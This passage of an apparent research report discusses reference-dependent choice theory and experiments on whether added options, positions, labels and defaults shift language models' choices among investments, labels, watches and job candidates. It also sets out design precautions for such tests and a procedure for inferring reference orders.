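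There is less human evidence for time preferences than for risk preferences. *Reference Dependence in Intertemporal Preference* reports an experiment with choice lists, in which people make a series of choices between payments over time. Reference points biased the estimated discount factors, and some of those reference points came from the list itself. So how a researcher lays out the options can affect how patient people appear, although the experiment did not test whether the earliest payday causes this effect.

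### Why the conditions fail together

In general, a chooser can violate WARP without violating Independence, or the reverse. Within the risk model this is impossible. Lim proves that if a chooser fits the model, the following statements are either all true or all false:

- Its choices satisfy WARP on every menu.
- Its choices satisfy Independence on every menu.
- A single expected-utility function explains all its choices.
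- Some single utility function, of whatever form, explains all its choices.

The 2019 draft adds transitivity of pairwise choices to the list. Similarly, in the time model, WARP holds if and only if Stationarity does, and either one implies ordinary exponential discounting.

To see why, suppose that two reference points come with different utility functions, which must then rank some pair of gambles differently. Lim shows that we can always find such a pair in which both gambles are riskier and more attractive than the two reference points. If all four options are on the menu, the safer reference point determines the utility function, and the chooser takes one gamble of the pair. If we remove the safer reference point, the other one determines the utility function, and the chooser switches to the other gamble. This switch violates WARP, so a chooser that never violates WARP must use the same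 utility function throughout, and Independence then holds as well. A similar argument works in the other direction. Mixing gambles with a third one can change how safe the safest option is, and any difference between the utility functions then causes a violation of Independence.

If the assistant fits the model, it cannot both be more risk averse around guaranteed sums and choose consistently between funds on every menu. If its choices show an Allais pattern, then on some menu the presence of a guaranteed account it rejects will change which fund it buys for its principal, whether or not anyone could exploit the change.

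Hyperbolic discounting, the best-known explanation of present bias, differs from the model in how it responds to added options. In a common form, it values a payment x after t days at x/(1 + kt), where a higher k means more impatience. With k = 0.15, $20 tomorrow is worth about 17.4, so the chooser takes $18 today. But $20 in four days is worth 12.5 and $18 in three days about 12.4, so the chooser waits for the $20. This is the same present bias as before. If we add $10 today to the second menu, the chooser still takes the $20. The value of each payment depends only on its own size and date, so adding an option can't reverse the preference between two others.

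A related version, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, also never violates WARP. It applies an extra penalty to every delayed payment, so present bias arises only when one of the payments is available now. In Lim's model, the switch from the sooner payment to the later one can come at any delay.

The same contrast holds for gambles. Rank-dependent utility and most other explanations of the Allais paradox keep a single ranking, so they overlap with Lim's model only in ordinary expected utility. A theory with reference points can also keep a single ranking. *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026) requires Independence only for mixtures that leave the reference point unchanged and move no outcome from gain to loss or back. This resembles Lim's approach, but the reference point is one of the gamble's own possible outcomes. The other options on the menu don't affect it, and the ranking of gambles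 is complete and transitive.

This gives us a way to tell the two kinds of explanation apart. An experimenter can find a chooser that shows the Allais pattern or present bias when choosing between two options, then add a safe or early option that it will reject. If the choice between the original options reverses in the predicted direction, a single odd ranking cannot explain it. If the choice doesn't reverse, the outcome is harder to interpret. Lim's result covers every possible menu, but on any particular menu the change in preferences may be too small to alter the choice, or so large that the chooser takes the added option. In the gamble example, u(3000) had to be between 0.8 and 0.9 with the sure sum available. The experimenter would therefore need to try several sure sums or early payments before concluding that a chooser had a single odd ranking.

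### Fairness

Lim applies the same approach to sharing money. Each option gives x dollars to the chooser and y to someone else, and the most equal split on the menu is the reference point r. The chooser values an option at x + v_r(y), where v_r(y) is the value it places on the other person's payment, and a more equal reference point makes it more willing to give. For example, someone might keep $8 and give $2 rather than keep $7 and give $3, but switch to giving $3 when an even $5 split is also available. They would switch if the even split raises the value of giving the third dollar from, say, 0.8 to 1.2, while giving a fourth and fifth is still not worth the $2 it costs. The opposite switch, from giving $3 to giving $2 when the even split appears, would contradict the model. In this model, choices satisfy WARP exactly when they satisfy quasi-linearity, which requires that adding the same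 amount to the chooser's own payment in two options leave their ranking unchanged.

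## Collecting a model's choices so that menu effects can be seen

To test whether an added option changes a model's choice, an experimenter compares the model's answers to two prompts that ideally differ only in that option. In practice, the added option may also move the others down the list, change their letters or carry a "recommended" tag, and any of these can affect the answer.

### Options, wording and menus

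The experimenter first writes one description of each option and uses it word for word on every menu. The question and any surrounding task also stay the same. Otherwise a change of wording could be mistaken for a menu effect.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, measured how much a model's choices depend on the surrounding task. They asked five models to compare countries in pairs, for example on which has the more interesting culture. They posed each question alone and within writing tasks, such as a news article or a Reddit post. For each model and question they compared every pair of settings, and the choices differed significantly in 37% of the 300 comparisons. Changing the setting affected choices far more than paraphrasing the question or changing the temperature did. A menu effect may therefore hold in one setting but not in another. Experimenters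 can repeat the full set of menus in other settings, but should compare menus only within the same setting.

The second step is to offer every menu of two or more options, so that each option is at some point the one added to a smaller menu. Four options give 11 menus, five give 26 and six give 57. Suppose the experimenter adds only the guaranteed account to the two funds, and the assistant switches to the steadier fund. The switch could be due to the guarantee or to the longer list. If adding a worthless lottery ticket instead has the same effect, the guarantee is probably not the cause.

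The smaller menus matter too, because only the pairs that include the account can contradict the ordered-reference model here.

### Positions, labels and repeats

Language models often favour particular letters or positions. Suppose an assistant favours whichever option is labelled A, and the riskier fund is labelled A on the two-fund menu. When the experimenter adds the guaranteed account at the top, the riskier fund becomes B and loses its advantage over the steadier one. The assistant then seems more cautious when a guarantee is offered, as Lim's model predicts, even though the relabelling caused the change.

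The remedy is to show each menu in every order and average the results. A pair has two orders, a menu of three has six and a menu of four has 24, so the 11 menus from four options need 60 prompts. The letters that label the options need to be rotated separately. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) cites experiments by Zheng and colleagues that trace the bias to the letters rather than to the order of the options, though position effects also occur in portfolio choice. Trying every assignment of letters in every order would raise the 60 prompts to 744. Assigning letters at random takes fewer prompts and is usually good enough.

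The experimenter should then repeat each prompt, because a model that samples its answers will sometimes answer the same prompt differently. Trhlik and colleagues repeated each query 20 times in each setting. If a model picks the riskier fund half the time on both of two menus, its rates of picking that fund in 20 answers from each menu will typically differ by 10 or 15 percentage points by chance. With 400 answers from each menu, the typical gap is about three points. The experimenter should also shuffle the prompts, so that if a hosted model changes partway through the study, the change does not affect only one menu.

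Experimenters should also record refusals. If a model refuses more often when the account is on the menu, and the experimenter discards the refusals, the remaining answers may come from a different mix of prompts, so their average could change even if no individual preference did.

### Defaults, recommendations and earlier answers

Defaults and recommendations can shift choices more than most added options would. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, gave 14 models a game that psychologists had used with people. Players choose between baskets of prizes. Most of the prizes' values start out hidden, and players can spend points to reveal individual values before choosing. In some rounds, the game offers one basket as a default, which the player can accept or decline at the start.

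People chose the basket 88% of the time when it was offered as the default, compared with 51% when it wasn't. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and two other models accepted the default every time. The default was often a good basket, so accepting it was usually a good choice. Suggestions were a stricter test because the game picked the suggested basket at random. People accepted 35% of suggestions made at the start of a round, and eight of the models accepted significantly more.

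Stronger reasoning models, including o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did not differ significantly from people on defaults or suggestions. But a default raised people's own rate of choosing that option by 37 points, so a model that resembles people can still be affected. More reasoning made models less likely to follow a default, but it also cost more. For GPT-5 in the default game, low reasoning effort cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal effort, and medium effort more than 100 times as much. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

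One version of the game added an extra basket after the player had made a provisional choice, and suggested taking it. People took it 25% of the time, while rates for individual models ranged from 7% to 77%. Because the game both added the basket and suggested it, we cannot tell from these rates how adding it alone would have affected choices.

Keeping a default constant is awkward if the default option is missing from some menus. The simplest design has no default and no recommendation, but this is harder to achieve with agents that work on real websites. The MIT Media Lab ran more than 80,000 experiments with 17 shopping agents and found that order, ratings, prices and nudges strongly influenced the agents' choices, far more than people's. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) points out that such nudges are ordinary features of websites rather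 than attacks. On a shopping site, adding a product may change which one carries the "best seller" badge, so an experimenter needs a copy of the site in which the badges stay on the same products.

Finally, each prompt needs a fresh context, with no earlier questions or carried-over memory. Gu, Wang and Han (2025) warn in *Alignment Revisited* that a model tends to stay consistent with its earlier responses in the same chat. An assistant that has just picked the riskier of two funds might stick with it when the account is added, which would hide a real reversal. Earlier questions can also create a false reversal, because if the pairs always come first, a change on the full menu may come from the earlier conversation rather than from the added option.

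### A worked design: the Jev study

In October 2026 Rajput and colleagues published a test that takes most of these precautions. They tested Jev, a commercial model that receives a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option. Jev does not write answers, so they could read its probabilities directly. They made 299,463 calls to the model, and the main run cost less than $7.

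Jev was asked to label messages by what the sender wanted and news articles by topic. For each text, A was the correct label and B was the wrong label that Jev had rated highest in a preliminary run. The researchers asked Jev to choose between A and B, then added a third label, C, and checked whether the odds between A and B had changed, which would violate IIA. The main analysis used the 647 texts on which Jev had given both A and B at least a 5% chance.

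The researchers fixed their hypotheses, texts, added labels and analysis code before taking any measurements. This matters because they made ten main comparisons, testing five kinds of added label in each of two collections of messages. Even if no effect existed, ten independent comparisons would have a 40% chance of producing at least one result that passed the usual 5% test. The researchers adjusted for this and had committed in advance to reporting all ten.

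They showed the pairs in both orders and the triples in all six. For the main comparison, they put C last, averaged over the two orders of A and B, and used the same number of calls with and without C. They also shuffled the calls and rejected any response from a different version of Jev. At the end, they repeated 15,000 calls and found no drift.

Identical calls to Jev often return slightly different probabilities. Simply measuring how far the odds moved would therefore suggest an effect even if there were none, because random differences never average to zero once we ignore their sign. The researchers dealt with this by running every menu twice. Let ΔL be the measured shift in the log-odds of A against B when C is added, n₂ the difference between two runs of the pair, and n₃ the difference between two runs of the triple. They then calculated

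y = ΔL² − (n₂² + n₃²)/2.

Suppose the true shift is d, and random error has variance σ₂² for the pair and σ₃² for the triple. Then ΔL² averages d² + σ₂² + σ₃². The difference between two runs of the same menu includes the random error from each run, so n₂² averages 2σ₂² and n₃² averages 2σ₃². Subtracting half the sum of n₂² and n₃² from ΔL² therefore leaves d² on average. With a true shift of 0.3 and a standard error of 0.1 for each menu, ΔL² averages 0.11, the correction averages 0.02, and the square root of the remaining 0.09 is 0.3. The researchers averaged y over all the texts before taking the square root, so shifts in opposite directions do not cancel.

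### What adding a label did to Jev's odds

The study measures shifts in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm. A shift of one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72, so odds of 2 to 1 become about 5.4 to 1. A shift of 0.3 nats moves a probability of 70% to about 63% or 76%, depending on the direction, and a full nat moves it to about 46% or 86%.

Every kind of added label changed the odds by more than chance would explain. The table gives results for the two collections of messages, where run-to-run noise was 0.15 to 0.17 nats.

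| Added label | Typical size of shift (nats) | Average shift towards the correct label (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated subject | 0.20–0.23 | 0.05 |
| Random label from the same set | 0.20–0.21 | 0.03 |
| Similar to the correct label | 0.26–0.31 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Similar to the wrong label | 0.24–0.32 | 0.10 |
| Paraphrase of the wrong label | 0.43–0.52 | 0.36 |

The two columns measure different things. A label similar to the correct one moved the odds by almost 0.3 nats on a typical text. It raised them on some texts and lowered them on others, so the average change was close to zero. An experimenter who looked only at averages would have missed these shifts.

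The direction of the larger average shifts fits ordinary substitution, as with the red and blue buses. A label similar to the wrong answer took probability mainly from the wrong answer. When a paraphrase of the wrong answer was added, the correct label's probability fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%, whereas Luce's rule predicts about 49%. The opposite pattern, in which an added option helps the one it resembles, did not appear.

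The position of the added label also mattered. A label similar to the wrong answer produced an average shift of 0.18 nats when it came first on the list and 0.10 when it came last. A study that always added the new option at the top would have reported nearly twice the effect of one that always added it at the bottom.

The shift also grew with the length of the list. When the researchers padded the list with unrelated labels, the typical shift rose from 0.26 nats with four options to 0.68 with 32 and 1.02 with 255. When they used labels from the same set until those ran out, the shift was 0.80 at 255. At that length, the unrelated labels also moved the odds away from the correct answer by 0.31 nats on average. A test for a reference point therefore needs a control menu of equal length. The experimenter can compare the two funds plus the account with the same two funds plus another option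 that the assistant will rarely choose.

Two other systems provide a comparison for Jev's numbers. One scores each label separately, so adding a label should not change its odds. They moved by only 0.01 to 0.03 nats, so the method does not produce large shifts of its own. The other, a small language model, had the whole list in its prompt, as a chat assistant would, and its odds moved by 0.70 to 1.10 nats.

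These shifts rarely changed the answer. Across all the banking messages, Jev's top choice changed in 5% to 6% of cases after an ordinary label was added, in 15% after a paraphrase, and in about 1% between identical calls.

All of this concerns classification rather than preference. Each text has a correct label, and the other labels on the list may be evidence about what that label means, so a model could reasonably revise its judgement in light of them. By contrast, an account that the assistant turns down is no evidence about the quality of the two funds. The study also never offered C with only one of the original labels, so it cannot test the ordered-reference model. It doesn't rule out a random utility model either. Rajput and colleagues leave the question of whether an added option can ever raise another's probability for later work. Their method would also work for preferences, but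 it might give different numbers.

### How the response format changes the answer

The answer format also has to stay the same across menus. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses two versions of a forced choice between two options. In one, the model may reply only with "A" or "B", and in the other it reasons before giving a letter. These formats can produce different answers. *From Retrieval to Weights* cites evidence that the option with the highest first-token probability often differs from the answer the model then writes, especially in models that are worse at following instructions. The written answers also changed less when researchers reordered the options. If a model replies with one letter on short menus but reasons on long ones, the change of format could produce a reversal.

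Forced choice also hides indifference. A model that finds the two funds equally good still has to name one, and may name the other on the next menu. One remedy is to allow an answer such as "equal" or "it depends". *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 24 models. When asked to compare values in the abstract, the models gave one of these neutral answers between 48% and 100% of the time. The study also measured the correlation between each model's ranking of values and its forced choices in concrete dilemmas. Allowing neutral answers to the abstract questions raised this correlation from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for the largest Llama 3.1 model, apparently because it removed weak preferences. Allowing them in the dilemmas too brought the correlation to around zero or below for many models, because few definite choices remained.

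In a menu experiment, "it depends" is an added option, so it should appear on every menu or on none. Researchers can use a separate set of prompts to measure indifference without affecting the main comparison.

Hung (August 2026) compared formats more directly in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*. He asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and repetitive work, in five formats. One was a forced choice, and in another the model predicted its own choice. In two others, he offered points for accepting an outcome and looked for the level at which the model stopped taking them, using numerical levels in one and verbal levels in the other. In the last, he asked for an exchange rate between outcomes.

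Forced choices and predictions of those choices ranked the outcomes almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. The two formats with points, one numerical and one verbal, had a correlation of 0.86 with each other. But forced choice had a correlation of only 0.01 with the numerical version and −0.29 with the verbal one. Hung notes that he had to write part of the verbal version himself, so an error in its wording could explain the negative correlation, but not the lack of agreement with the numerical version.

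Hung's main result is that 87.6% of the variation specific to a model changed with the format. On simulated data with no format effect, the same calculation gave 28% on average. The 87.6% figure covers only differences in how the models rank the outcomes. It excludes any ranking that all the models share, so it does not mean that 87.6% of every measured preference comes from the format. It is also based on five of the eight models, because the other three, including Claude Opus 4.8, gave too few usable answers. The share of usable answers was lowest for exchange rates, at 71.9%, compared with 92.3% for the verbal levels.

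Adding formats would help much more than adding repeats. Hung's design scored 0.35 on his measure of how well a model's ranking carries over to new formats and repeats, where 1 is perfect. Doubling the number of repeats would raise the score only to 0.38, while doubling the number of formats would raise it to 0.52.

Some of this format effect may be a menu effect. The formats with points put the outcome on a list with other options that also earn points, while a forced choice sets it against one other outcome. Hung's design cannot separate the effect of the format from the effect of the menu. *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) kept the options the same across formats. GPT-5.4 either chose between three ways of handling emotions at work or rated each of them from 1 to 5, and the pattern of results was largely the same. This result, from one model and one task, suggests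 that results may differ less between formats when the menu stays the same.

Other evidence on the effect of question format is mixed. *GYROval* (2026) reviews studies of cultural values in which removing the forced choice strengthened the measured effect, and others in which answers were fairly consistent between multiple-choice and open questions. Numerical ratings are no more reliable as a standard. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether the numbers models give for a person's preferences could come from a single stable utility measured in dollars, and found that they could not.

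Asking a model about its principles is a poor substitute for observing its choices. Gu and colleagues asked models general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then gave them specific cases. The share of answers that followed a principle differed between the general questions and the specific cases by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For questions about risk, the gap was 47 points for GPT-4.1 and 26 for Gemini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions, so the researchers left it out of the comparison.

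Not all of these gaps are contradictions. GPT-4.1 endorsed sacrificing one person to save five but would not have a car swerve into two people to save five, and someone could consistently hold both views. Still, a client whose assistant calls itself "moderately risk averse" cannot tell from that which fund it will buy, let alone whether offering a guaranteed account would change the purchase. The experimenter has to collect actual choices, using one format for all the menus, and then repeat the whole set in a second format to see whether the same reversals appear.

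## Does an added option change what current models choose?

Two studies from 2026 tested whether language models choose consistently when the options change. One offered investments and the other watches. None of the 14 models fully met the researchers' standard of consistency. Choice frequencies often changed substantially. Outright reversals were probably much rarer, but neither study counted them.

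### Twelve models choosing investments

Buchanan and Foster tested seven open-weight models and five closed ones, all available in June 2026. They described each investment by its expected return and its standard deviation, which measures how much the return varies. The models answered with one letter and no reasoning. Each model received six scores between 0 and 1:

- **Completeness** is the probability that the model answers with one of the letters on offer.
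- **Label invariance**, which Buchanan and Foster call reflexivity, is 1 if the model gives both letters the same probability when they stand for identical investments. It is 0 if one letter gets everything.
- **Monotonicity** is how often the model favours an investment with a higher return and less risk.
- **Transitivity** is how often the model's choices from three pairs avoid a cycle.
- **Continuity** is how often the model passes through indifference as the researchers gradually turn an investment it ranks below some benchmark into one it ranks above.
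- **IIA** measures how well the odds between two investments hold when the researchers add a third with a lower return and more risk than either.

All 12 models scored 1 on monotonicity and continuity. Eleven scored above 0.95 on transitivity, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.86. Every model scored at least 0.90 on completeness except the larger Llama, which scored 0.76. The models did much worse on the other two measures.

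If the third investment multiplies or divides the odds by k, the IIA score is 2/(1 + k), so a score of 0.5 means the odds changed by a factor of three. The last column of the table converts each score to k, assuming k is the same on every menu.

| Model | Label invariance | IIA | Implied change in odds (k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 0.920 | 1.2 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.088 | 0.824 | 1.4 |
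| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.802 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.269 | 0.763 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.014 | 0.644 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 0.586 | 2.4 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 0.503 | 3.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.498 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.797 | 0.327 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.001 | 0.322 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 0.301 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 | 0.122 | 15.4 |

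Three models scored 0.000 on label invariance, which means they put practically all the probability on one letter even though both letters stood for the same investment. Buchanan and Foster removed this bias from the IIA scores by presenting the investments in different orders and averaging. They still suspect that label bias and low IIA scores have a common cause because, apart from Gemma 2, the two open-weight models with the lowest IIA scores also had severe label bias. But across all 12 models the correlation between the two scores is only about 0.24. Gemini has one of the better IIA scores despite its extreme label bias, and Gemma 2's is among the worst even though it has little label bias.

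Sampling error lowers some of the scores. Buchanan and Foster had to estimate the Claude and GPT models' probabilities from repeated answers, 50 for each menu of three. If a model picked each of two investments half the time, whether or not the third was offered, comparing 50 answers from each menu would still give an average score of about 0.84, because any chance difference between the two sets of answers lowers the score. The open-weight scores have no sampling error, so it can't explain those models' failures.

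The scores also depend on how strong a model's preferences are. With risk held constant, an extra percentage point of return raises the log-odds of choosing an investment by about 1.5 for Gemma 4 but only about 0.04 for the smaller Llama. The third investment therefore had the same effect as a change in return of about two percentage points for Gemma 4 and about four for Llama. Llama has the best IIA score in the table largely because its preferences are so weak. Similarly, when Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned copies of one model to respond more strongly to the investments, the score fell from 0.95 to 0.50.

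Rewording the prompt had little effect on the overall results. Gemma 4 scored between 0.12 and 0.28 under three wordings, and the smaller Llama between 0.84 and 0.92.

### Strength and direction of preference

Buchanan and Foster conclude that a dominated third investment changes the strength of a preference more than its direction, so the instability shows only when the assistant is nearly indifferent between the other two. Suppose the assistant's log-odds of choosing the riskier fund over the steadier one are 4, so it picks the riskier fund 98% of the time. If a third investment lowers the log-odds by 1.5, the assistant still picks the riskier fund over the steadier one 92% of the time. But if the log-odds start at 1, the same shift lowers the riskier fund's share from 73% to 38%, and the assistant now favours the steadier fund.

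They did not count how often the third investment changed the favourite, but they did measure how often position changed it, including when a model was nearly indifferent. They showed the open-weight models each pair of investments twice, swapping the letters, and counted how often a model chose the same letter both times, and so a different investment. This never happened when one investment was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of pairs that traded return against risk, and in 42% of pairs that were equally good according to the model's estimated preferences. The average log-odds in these three groups, after correcting for position, were 6.1, 4.2 and 1.8.

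The letter decided which investment the model chose in 14% of real trade-offs. This matters more than Buchanan and Foster allow, since they write in their main text that position bias affects only choices between identical investments and so has no economic consequence.

The Jev study by Rajput and colleagues gives more direct evidence on added options. Adding an ordinary label rarely changed Jev's top answer overall, but it did so 14% to 16% of the time on contested messages, where both original labels had a reasonable chance. Some of these changes may have been switches to the added label itself, which would not be reversals.

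PrefGraph's *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, the documentation for a software package that checks choices for consistency, reports clear reversals by GPT-4o-mini, an older model. The tests covered workplace decisions, such as what to do with a support ticket or a job application. At temperature 0, the model's choices from 15 menus fitted a single ranking in 74% to 92% of cases, depending on the task. The model made 37 reversals across 250 combinations of a case and a prompt, and 15 of those reversals involved job applications. For one applicant, it chose a phone interview over putting the application on hold, but it chose the hold when automatic rejection was also available.

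Random variation probably explains few of these reversals. When the testers sampled 20 answers per menu at a higher temperature, only 8% to 12% of menus produced mixed answers. But the documentation does not mention shuffling the options, so position effects may explain some of the reversals.

### Eighteen watches

Buchanan and Foster's IIA score doesn't show whether a random utility model could explain the choices, because it measures only the odds between the original two investments, not how often the model picked the third. In December 2026, Chang and colleagues tested random utility directly by asking GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash to choose among 18 Apple Watches that differed in features such as size, colour and price. They told each model that it was spending its own money and had to pick exactly one watch.

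The study used 8,807 menus: all 153 pairs of watches, all 816 menus of three, and a random 3% of the larger menus. Each model answered 2,000 times per menu, with the watches in a new random order each time, for a total of about 17.6 million answers per model.

There are about 6.4 quadrillion ways to rank 18 watches. Chang and colleagues calculated the distance between the observed choice frequencies and the closest frequencies that any fixed mixture of these rankings could produce. A distance of zero would mean a perfect fit.

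| Model | Distance | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 13.39 | 11.94 to 14.84 | 0.000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7.22 | 5.45 to 8.99 | 0.000 |

The test rejects every random utility model for both systems. The p-values, which come from 10,000 simulated datasets, round to zero, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. GPT-6 Luna's choices were further from fitting such a model than DeepSeek's, and the difference is significant at the 10% level.

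Each distance combines the errors from all 8,807 menus. If the error were spread evenly, GPT-6 Luna's distance would correspond to moving about ten percentage points of probability from one watch to another on every menu, and DeepSeek's to moving about five.

This result is stronger than a failure of IIA, which can happen even with fixed rankings, as with the red and blue buses. A language model could fail IIA if it behaved like a different shopper each time it answered, with some shoppers caring about price and others about size. Rejecting random utility means the mixture of shoppers must change with the menu.

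Random utility also limits the combined effect of adding several options. Suppose an assistant picks the riskier fund 60% of the time when the only alternative is the steadier fund. Adding a bond lowers this to 50%, and adding the guaranteed account instead also lowers it to 50%. The bond therefore displaces the riskier fund in 10% of the assistant's rankings, and so does the account. Together they can displace it in at most 20%, so the riskier fund should keep at least 40% when all four options are available. If its share fell to 30%, no mixture of rankings could explain the choices, even if no option's share ever rose when another was added. The 40% minimum comes from one of the Block–Marschak inequalities. When choices from every menu are known, random utility can explain them if and only if they satisfy all of these inequalities.

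Shuffling the watches removes some position effects but not all. A model that always picked the first watch on a shuffled list would in effect be picking at random, which a random utility model can reproduce. But a random utility model can fail if position matters more on longer lists. Suppose a model picks the worst watch 1% of the time from a pair, but on a list of ten it goes by position alone half the time. The worst watch's share then rises to at least 5%, and no random utility model allows a watch's share to rise when options are added. Most of the menus had four or more watches, so this kind of effect could have contributed to the rejection. The distance also doesn't show which watches affected which.

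### Decoys and compromises in people

Psychologists and consumer researchers have studied particular kinds of added option since the early 1980s. In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described what is now called the attraction effect. They added a decoy that was worse than one option, the target, in every respect, but worse than the competing option in only some. People then chose the target more often, as in the laptop example. No random utility model can explain this effect, because in these models adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen.

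*Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) summarises later work that found the effect in policy choices and hiring, and in monkeys and frogs. Some researchers failed to reproduce it. Huber and colleagues replied in 2014 that it appears consistently when experimenters keep the main features of the original design.

In the compromise effect, which Itamar Simonson described in 1989, the added option is extreme rather than inferior. Someone might choose a £400 camera over an £800 one, but choose the £800 camera when a £1,500 one is also available, because the £800 camera is now the middle option.

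The attraction and compromise effects may need different explanations. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) studies a rule that scores options by how they rank on each attribute. The rule can produce the attraction effect, because a decoy raises the target's rank on an attribute without raising the competitor's. But it cannot make a compromise the most popular choice. Among three cameras, for example, the middle one ranks second on both price and quality, while each extreme ranks first on one and third on the other. If each step in rank is worth the same, the middle camera cannot beat both extremes.

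### Early decoy tests on language models

The first tests of language models copied these experiments. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) asked models to choose between products that differed in price and quality, with and without a decoy. Each score was the target's share of choices with the decoy minus its share without it. For seven models from the GPT-3, T5 and Mistral families, nine of the 14 scores were negative, the opposite of the attraction effect. Some of these scores had little to do with decoys. The original GPT-3 almost always picked the last option on the list, and one version of T5 already picked the more expensive target nearly every time, so a decoy could hardly raise its share. GPT-4's score was 0.38 when the target was the more expensive product, but only 0.05 when it was the cheaper one.

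Valkanova and Yordanov had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 act as recruiters, and averaged their choices over all six orders of the three candidates. For a nursing job, the target candidate had three years of experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, while the competitor had six and three. The decoy had two and five, so it was worse than the target on both counts. Adding such a decoy made the models more likely to choose the target in all six jobs, except when GPT-4 was hiring a mechanical engineer. Warning the models about the effect did not reliably reduce it. An applicant could in principle exploit it by submitting a second, weaker CV under another name.

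GPT-4 also showed strong signs of a compromise effect. *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025) reports attraction and compromise effects in several GPT models, along with a repulsion effect, in which a decoy makes a similar option less popular. Attraction and repulsion shift choices in opposite directions, so knowing that a model responds to decoys is not enough to predict its choice.

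These studies are now mainly of historical interest because developers have replaced the models they tested. The later watch study shows that menu effects occur in newer models even when no researcher has chosen a decoy to produce them. The Jev study, also later, found the opposite of the attraction effect it had predicted, and giving the labels neutral names such as "Option 37" did not weaken the shifts in odds. But a similar label differs from an inferior product, so the attraction effect might still appear in purchases.

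Findings also differ on options that are worse than both of the others. Valkanova and Yordanov found that such candidates had little influence on choices, but Buchanan and Foster found that such investments changed GPT-4o's odds more than fivefold. The choice of measure may explain part of the difference. If an investment's share falls from 99% to 95%, its odds fall by a factor of five, but its share falls by only four percentage points.

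Context can still change what newer models choose. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports 140,000 trials with 12 models, varying cues in the prompt that lead people to focus on either quality or price. The cues substantially changed the choices of all 12 models, including frontier models, and reasoning before answering sometimes made the effect larger. The options stayed the same, so this is evidence about the effect of wording, not of changing the options offered.

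### What this implies about reference points

No published study appears to have fitted the ordered-reference model to a language model's choices. Existing data bear on it only indirectly.

Buchanan and Foster's design could not refute the general version of Lim's model. Their third investment is worse than both of the others, and the AI models always favoured the better investment in such comparisons. If adding the third investment switches the favourite from the riskier fund to the steadier one, we can make the third investment the reference point and assign that reference point a utility function that ranks the steadier fund first. Lim's model then fits the choices from all four menus. It can fit a switch in the other direction in the same way.

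Lim's risk model makes a more specific prediction, because the reference point must be the safest option. An investment with a lower return and more risk than both alternatives is hard to describe as the safest, so adding it should not change the choice between the other two. Their odds should also stay the same if the randomness in the answers does. The large shifts in odds suggest some other menu effect. If adding a guaranteed account also shifts the odds between two funds, a researcher would need to show that the shift is larger than, or different from, the one a bad investment causes in order to attribute that shift to Lim's model.

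The reversal in PrefGraph's hiring task also fits the general model, with automatic rejection as the reference point. It fits the compromise effect equally well, because putting an application on hold lies between rejection and an interview, so we can't distinguish between the two explanations from this reversal alone.

Showing that a model's preferences depend on a reference point requires rejecting random utility, because a fixed mixture of rankings would otherwise be a simpler explanation. But rejecting random utility does not favour reference points over other explanations, such as models attending less to each option on longer lists.

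The watch data could support a better test of the ordered-reference model. Chang and colleagues collected choices from about 92 four-watch menus, a random 3% of the total, and from every pair and set of three within each menu. A random chooser would rarely fit the model on four options, so the most common choices on these menus could show whether GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek fit it more often than chance, and whether a single reference order works for all 18 watches.

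## Finding the reference point and testing choices with it held fixed

Suppose we have one choice from every menu, such as GPT-6 Luna's most common answer for each group of watches. We can then find every reference order that fits those choices, or show that none does. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compare each menu with every smaller menu drawn from it, and list the reversals.
2. For each menu, look at the reversals among the choices from that menu and its sub-menus. In each reversal, cross out every option on the smaller of the two menus. Those options were available both times, so none of them can be the reference point of the menu we are checking.
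3. If any menu has no options left, reject the ordered-reference model.
4. Otherwise, take any option left on the full menu and put it at the top of the reference order. Then repeat this step with the menu of everything else.

### A worked example

Suppose the investment assistant can choose among the guaranteed account, a bond, the steadier fund and the riskier fund. The table shows invented choices from all 11 menus, along with the options that remain after step 2.

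| Menu | Choice | Possible reference points |
|---|---|---|
| Account, bond, steadier, riskier | Bond | Account |
| Account, bond, steadier | Bond | Account |
| Account, bond, riskier | Bond | Account |
| Account, steadier, riskier | Steadier | Account |
| Bond, steadier, riskier | Steadier | Bond |
| Account, bond | Bond | Either |
| Account, steadier | Steadier | Either |
| Account, riskier | Riskier | Either |
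| Bond, steadier | Steadier | Either |
| Bond, riskier | Riskier | Either |
| Steadier, riskier | Riskier | Either |

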